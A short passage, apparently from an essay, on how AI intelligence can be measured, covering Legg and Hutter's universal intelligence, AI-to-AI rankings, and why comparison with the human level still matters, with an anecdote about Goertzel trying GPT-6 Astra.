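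Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence and the generality metric of Hernández-Orallo and colleagues both allow such measurements, though somebody has to choose the weights or the difficulty scale. Testers could also compare AI systems only with one another, as they do with chess engines. Artificial Analysis already does this for office work. Such rankings can continue long after AI overtakes people, but they can't show whether people still have any advantage.

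People will presumably still want to know how AI compares with humans. The human level is an arbitrary point on the scale of possible intelligence, but it affects who gets hired, who can check an AI's work and who could stop it if something went wrong. Similarly, a temperature of 37 degrees Celsius has no special importance in physics, but doctors care about it because it is the normal temperature of the human body. Even Goertzel judges AI by comparing it with a human. After trying GPT-6 Astra, he told Musser that it only did things he could do himself, but faster.
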